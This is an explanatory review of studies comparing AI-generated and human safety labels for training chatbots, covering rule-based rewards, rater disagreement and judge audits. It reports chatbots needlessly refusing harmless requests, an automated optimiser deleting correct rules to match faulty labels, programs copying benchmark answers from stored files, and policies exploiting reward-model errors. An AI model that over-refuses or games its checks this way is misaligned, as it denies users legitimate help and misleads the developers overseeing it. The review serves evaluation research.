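No published study seems to meet all these conditions, but three come close: Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024).

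| | Constitutional AI | RLAIF vs. RLHF | Rule Based Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | A language model with 16 written principles | A large PaLM 2 model with two worked examples | A model about the size of GPT-4, answering narrow yes-or-no questions |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Different models | The same model | One model, fine-tuned on different safe answers |
| Evaluators | Crowdworkers | Three raters per response | Members of the research team |
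| Measure of helpfulness | Crowdworkers' preferences | None for the harmlessness test | Refusals of harmless requests |

### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces human harm labels with a written list of principles. It starts from a chatbot trained only to be helpful. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, this chatbot recommends an app. The developers have it criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it, four times per prompt. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewrites.

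In the next stage, the fine-tuned model generated two responses to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. Another language model received both responses along with a principle, and the probabilities it assigned to the options "A" and "B" became the label. Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons, which supplied all the helpfulness labels.

The comparison chatbot learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted 8,135 of these harmlessness choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The chatbots trained on AI labels rated significantly higher than the one trained on human labels.

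However, the setup of the comparison favoured the AI labels. The chatbot trained with AI labels began reinforcement learning from the model trained on rewrites, while the one trained with human labels began from a pretrained model with no safety training. The human labels also came from an earlier project in which Anthropic had asked workers only which response was more harmless. A response like "I can't answer that" harms nobody, so these labels probably rewarded evasion. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told workers to prefer explanations over evasion when two responses were equally harmless.

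This instruction probably affected the result. The harmlessness rating of the chatbot trained on human labels fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness. The same chatbot kept improving on a separate scale of absolute harm, scored by a model trained on workers' ratings. Part of the gap between the two chatbots therefore reflects how they declined requests, which matters to users but is distinct from harm.

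The AI labels were still easier to change. When the chatbot became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles, whereas changing the human labels would have meant collecting new ones. They also found that probabilities worked much better as labels than zeros and ones, as Lee and colleagues later did with Jev. With too much training, however, the chatbot began adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most hostile prompts.

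### RLAIF against RLHF

The Google study had a cleaner design. It used more than 40,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which already had human labels, and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 chatbot, with the same prompts and method.

Human raters classified 64% of the original chatbot's responses as harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. The difference between the two trained chatbots was statistically significant. It was almost unchanged after adjusting for response length, with rates of 78% for human labels and 91% for AI labels.

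The AI labels did better even though they matched the human ones on only about 72% of pairs. The reward model trained on the AI labels was slightly worse at predicting new human preferences, with an accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 72.1% for the model trained on human labels. One explanation is that the human labels were noisy. Another is that Anthropic's workers had compared two responses, while Google's raters judged each one separately, and the AI labels may have been closer to the raters' idea of harm.

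A third possibility is that the chatbot trained on AI labels refused more requests. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports no measure of helpfulness for this test, and a chatbot that refused every request would have scored close to 100%. The human labels came from the same Anthropic project whose workers had rewarded evasive answers, so the chatbot trained on them probably refused a lot too. Without refusal rates for both, the 12-point lead shows only that AI labels can make a chatbot less harmful.

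In a related test on summaries, the researchers trained two models, each using a different set of AI labels. People preferred one model's summaries 59% of the time. The AI labels for that model had matched human preferences slightly more often than the other set (78.0% against 76.1%), but its reward model had matched them less often (74.2% against 77.9%). A reward model's accuracy on existing human labels therefore does not reliably predict how good a model it will train.

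### How a rule-based reward works

OpenAI's method breaks the question of harm into narrower ones. The developers first decide how the chatbot should respond to each kind of request. The chatbot should answer harmless requests, briefly refuse criminal ones, and empathetically decline requests for self-harm methods. The developers then write propositions about the response, such as that it contains an apology or criticises the user. An LLM grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

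The reward adds these probabilities to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model:

reward = r_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is the probability of a proposition, or a combination of several, and each w is its weight. To fit the weights, a language model writes four responses of different quality to each prompt. For a request that calls for a refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one that complies. The rules determine the ranking, so nobody has to compare the responses. For each pair, the fitting procedure lowers

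loss = max(0, 1 + reward_worse − reward_better)

which reaches zero when the better response leads by at least 1.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. The weight is 2 for refusing, −2 for criticising the user and −3 for forbidden content, and the grader assigns every proposition a probability of either 0 or 1.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Added by the rules | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
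| Brief refusal | 0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.0 | +2 − 2 | 1.0 |
| Bomb instructions | 3.0 | −3 | 0.0 |

Before the rules apply, the instructions score 2.5 points higher than the brief refusal, which gives a loss of 3.5. With these weights, every better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one, so the loss is zero for all three pairs.

The reward has between 18 and 23 features, depending on the type of response, and a laptop can fit their weights in a couple of minutes. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, so the method needs a capable model.

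### Rules against human labels

For the human baseline, annotators who had worked under similar instructions for months rated four responses to each safety prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues then rated the finished chatbots' responses without seeing which model had written them, but the models' stock refusals differed in wording, which may have identified some of them. The table gives the results in percent, with F1 combining the two columns before it.

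| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With the rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained with rules had a higher F1 score because the chatbot trained on human labels refused too often. For example, the human-label chatbot declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball. But it gave no unsafe responses, so a developer who cares more about preventing harm than about avoiding unnecessary refusals could reasonably prefer it.

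The rule-trained chatbot's 97.3% is also less reassuring than it looks. The published standard errors suggest that this column covers all of the roughly 350 test prompts, only 70 of which called for a refusal. That would mean nine or ten unsafe responses, and if all of them were answers to those 70 prompts, the chatbot failed on about one in seven. On unsafe requests from real users, Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.8% of the rule-trained chatbot's responses and 1.2% of the human-labelled chatbot's.

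Mu and colleagues had to fix the human baseline before this comparison because an earlier version refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the rated sets for harmless prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These data made up just 1% of its training set. Even if the annotators rated every response correctly, they had rated too few needless refusals. The fix was to add a stock refusal to each set as a bad example.

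Combining human labels with rules also worked well. When the rules were added to a smaller chatbot's human-trained reward model, the share of harmless requests the chatbot answered rose from 75.3% to 91.7%, but the share of its responses without unsafe content fell from 99.3% to 96.2%.

### No direct test of a safety classifier

All three studies used general language models as judges. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a trained safety classifier with human labels in the same way. Alibaba's experiments with Qwen3Guard and Lee and colleagues' experiments with Jev compared automated rewards with one another. Dai and colleagues tried replacing the cost model in Safe RLHF with a plain classifier, but both were trained on human labels.

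*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) comes closer. It compares reward models trained on the same Anthropic data with either the original human labels or new ones that a model produced by applying five rules. The results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, suggested that the new labels could improve on the human ones. But RewardBench tests only the reward model, and the Google study's results on summaries show why that can be misleading.

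In a small experiment, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) trained a chatbot on 443 pairs with two sets of labels and five random seeds. The chatbot refused harmless requests 5.1 percentage points more often with a judge's labels than with labels shared across each prompt, while refusals of toxic requests barely changed. The experiment was exploratory, and about two thirds of the answers to harmless requests hit the length limit. The same design, with annotators' labels in one arm and a safety classifier's in the other, would directly compare training results under human and classifier supervision.

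Without that test, the evidence that AI labels can replace human ones comes from LLM graders. A safety classifier may do worse than an LLM grader because a safe-or-unsafe verdict can't distinguish a helpful refusal from an evasive one. But it may do better on harms its training covered in detail.

### How much people agree about harm

Each of these comparisons uses human judgement as the standard, but people often disagree about harm. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.79 in CourtGuard's test of attacks and only 0.21 in the human audit of Jev, which deliberately included disputed responses.

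The most detailed evidence comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 ratings of every conversation, while most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

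Google's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their verdicts differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" in 30% of conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Because the disagreement runs mostly in one direction, hiring more raters from the same crowd would not remove it. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that most people don't know or don't share.

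A majority vote also hides how divided people are. Suppose 40% of the public would call a conversation unsafe. If a developer picks three raters at random, there is a 35% chance that most of them will call it unsafe. With 104 raters, the chance is below 2%. With only three raters, the label on a disputed conversation can therefore depend on who was picked.

Agreement among raters within the same demographic group varied from group to group, and the ranking of the groups depended on how agreement was measured. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Neither measure shows which group was stricter.

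A fair comparison also has to specify whose judgement is the standard. A crowd might consider many refusals needless from a chatbot trained on labels that matched experts' views.

### Random and repeated errors

A majority vote among human annotators reduces random labeling errors, which are one reason to consider automated labels. If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. Querying the same classifier repeatedly doesn't reduce its errors, because it gives the same verdict each time.

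Random and consistent labeling errors affect training differently. If annotators wrongly pass a random 20% of harmful stories, a reward model trained on their labels still learns that such stories are usually harmful. If a classifier passes all of them, the reward model learns that they are safe, and more labels only reinforce the mistake. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports this kind of problem outside safety. AI labels were less accurate on certain types of task, and the reward model trained on them was poor at judging whether answers to those tasks were correct. This weakness was not visible in the overall results, where people still preferred the trained chatbot more often.

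In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that established annotation practices minimise noisy disagreement among human annotators, and they use human judgements to evaluate two guard models. But clearer instructions can't settle every dispute about values.

People also repeat one another's mistakes, especially when they follow the same vague instructions. Anthropic's workers rewarded evasive answers because nobody had told them to prefer an explanation. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people in most other countries. More annotators with the same instructions and background would probably have made the same choice.

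Mistakes can also enter after people have finished labelling. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automated system that rewrote a contract-checking program's instructions to raise its score. A software bug had changed some human verdicts from "violation" to "no violation". The system deleted correct tax rules from the instructions because, without them, the program's verdicts matched the faulty labels.

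The argument that human errors average out is therefore sound for careless slips but much weaker for shared misunderstandings. It also applies only to the labels. Once a developer trains a reward model on them, that model is as fixed as a classifier, and the chatbot can exploit its errors in the same way.

### What the labels cost

The widely quoted estimate of 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one is for labeling summaries, not harm. The AI figure covers two GPT-4 runs at 2023 prices, one for each order of the responses. The human figure covers one person reading 304 words at 11 cents per 50 words. Using a majority vote of three people to reduce noise would raise the human cost to about $2.00, and using five would raise it to $3.35.

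Measuring disagreement properly takes far more rater time. At the DICES project's median pace of about two minutes per conversation, 104 raters spend a combined three and a half hours or so on each one.

OpenAI's study does not report labelling costs, but its rule-based reward used 518 hand-labelled responses, compared with nearly 27,000 human ratings (four for each of about 6,700 prompts). Each of the 518 responses took more work to label because the researchers checked every proposition, and they also had to write and test the rules.

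When Mu and colleagues cut the human data to 518 responses as well, a smaller chatbot's F1 fell from 85.7 to 81.5, compared with 94.1 using the rules. The annotators differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small set of labels is more useful for tuning a grader than for training a reward model.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a method for deciding when a small model's verdict is too uncertain to accept. The small model first compares two responses. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a developer could send the case to people.

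The method depends on how closely the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs in one test, but its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 9.5 points by simulating several annotators. They gave the judge a few examples of one person's choices, repeated this with other people's choices, and averaged the resulting probabilities. When the simulated annotators disagree, the average confidence falls.

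The search for a threshold uses about 500 human-labelled pairs, starting very high and moving down in steps. Suppose that at one step the judge's confidence exceeds the threshold on 200 pairs, and its verdicts differ from the human labels on 20 of them. The observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be higher, with a 90% upper bound of about 13%. If the developer allows 15%, this threshold is acceptable and the search tries a lower one. It stops when the upper bound exceeds the limit.

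The system compared pairs of chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement with people. It gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. GPT-4 handled 17.5% of them, and cheaper models handled the rest. When GPT-4 alone judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

The undecided pairs were also harder for people. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer for these pairs, compared with 90.2% for the others. A single annotator's answer to such a case would often reflect only that person's opinion, so a developer should budget for several annotators.

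This approach suits a fixed dataset better than online training. If a harm judge left the same 36.8% of cases undecided in a run with 76,800 verdicts, like Lee and colleagues', people would have to judge about 28,000 responses. At a dollar each, their judgments would cost about $28,000, compared with about $2 for the automated judge, and training would have to wait for them at every step.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It held when Jung and colleagues tested it on chatbots that were not in the labelled set, but none of those chatbots had been trained against the judge. A target of 85% still allows 15% of the trusted verdicts to be wrong, and nobody reviews these errors unless the developer audits a sample of the trusted verdicts.

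### How many cases an audit needs

An audit can mislead if it is too small or reuses the cases that shaped the judge. Wahi tuned a language model to rate the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. On the 15 codebases used for tuning, its scores exactly matched those of senior engineers 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, with the same instructions, they matched 51.9% of the time.

These percentages correspond to 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the original 12 still matched in the larger set, the judge matched the reference scores for 16 of the 39 new codebases, or 41%. Those reference scores came from another model that Wahi's team had tuned to match the engineers, so some mismatches may be that model's errors. Matching exactly on a five-point scale is also harder than agreeing on a safe-or-unsafe verdict, so a harm judge's agreement might drop less.

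The 80% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 12 matches out of 15. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%, even before allowing for the tuning. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 250 cases not used in the tuning. OpenAI's 93.6% figure for its grader is based on far more examples, but they come from the set that Mu and colleagues used to tune the grader's instructions.

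Wahi recommends setting aside test cases before tuning begins and revealing only the overall score on them, so that nobody can adjust the judge to individual answers. Another safeguard is to plant a few cases whose official answer is wrong. One such case got into a contract test by accident and exposed programs that were copying the answers from stored files, because no genuine analysis would have produced it. A developer could deliberately mislabel a few responses in a safety benchmark for the same purpose. A judge that agrees with all the false labels has probably seen the benchmark during training.
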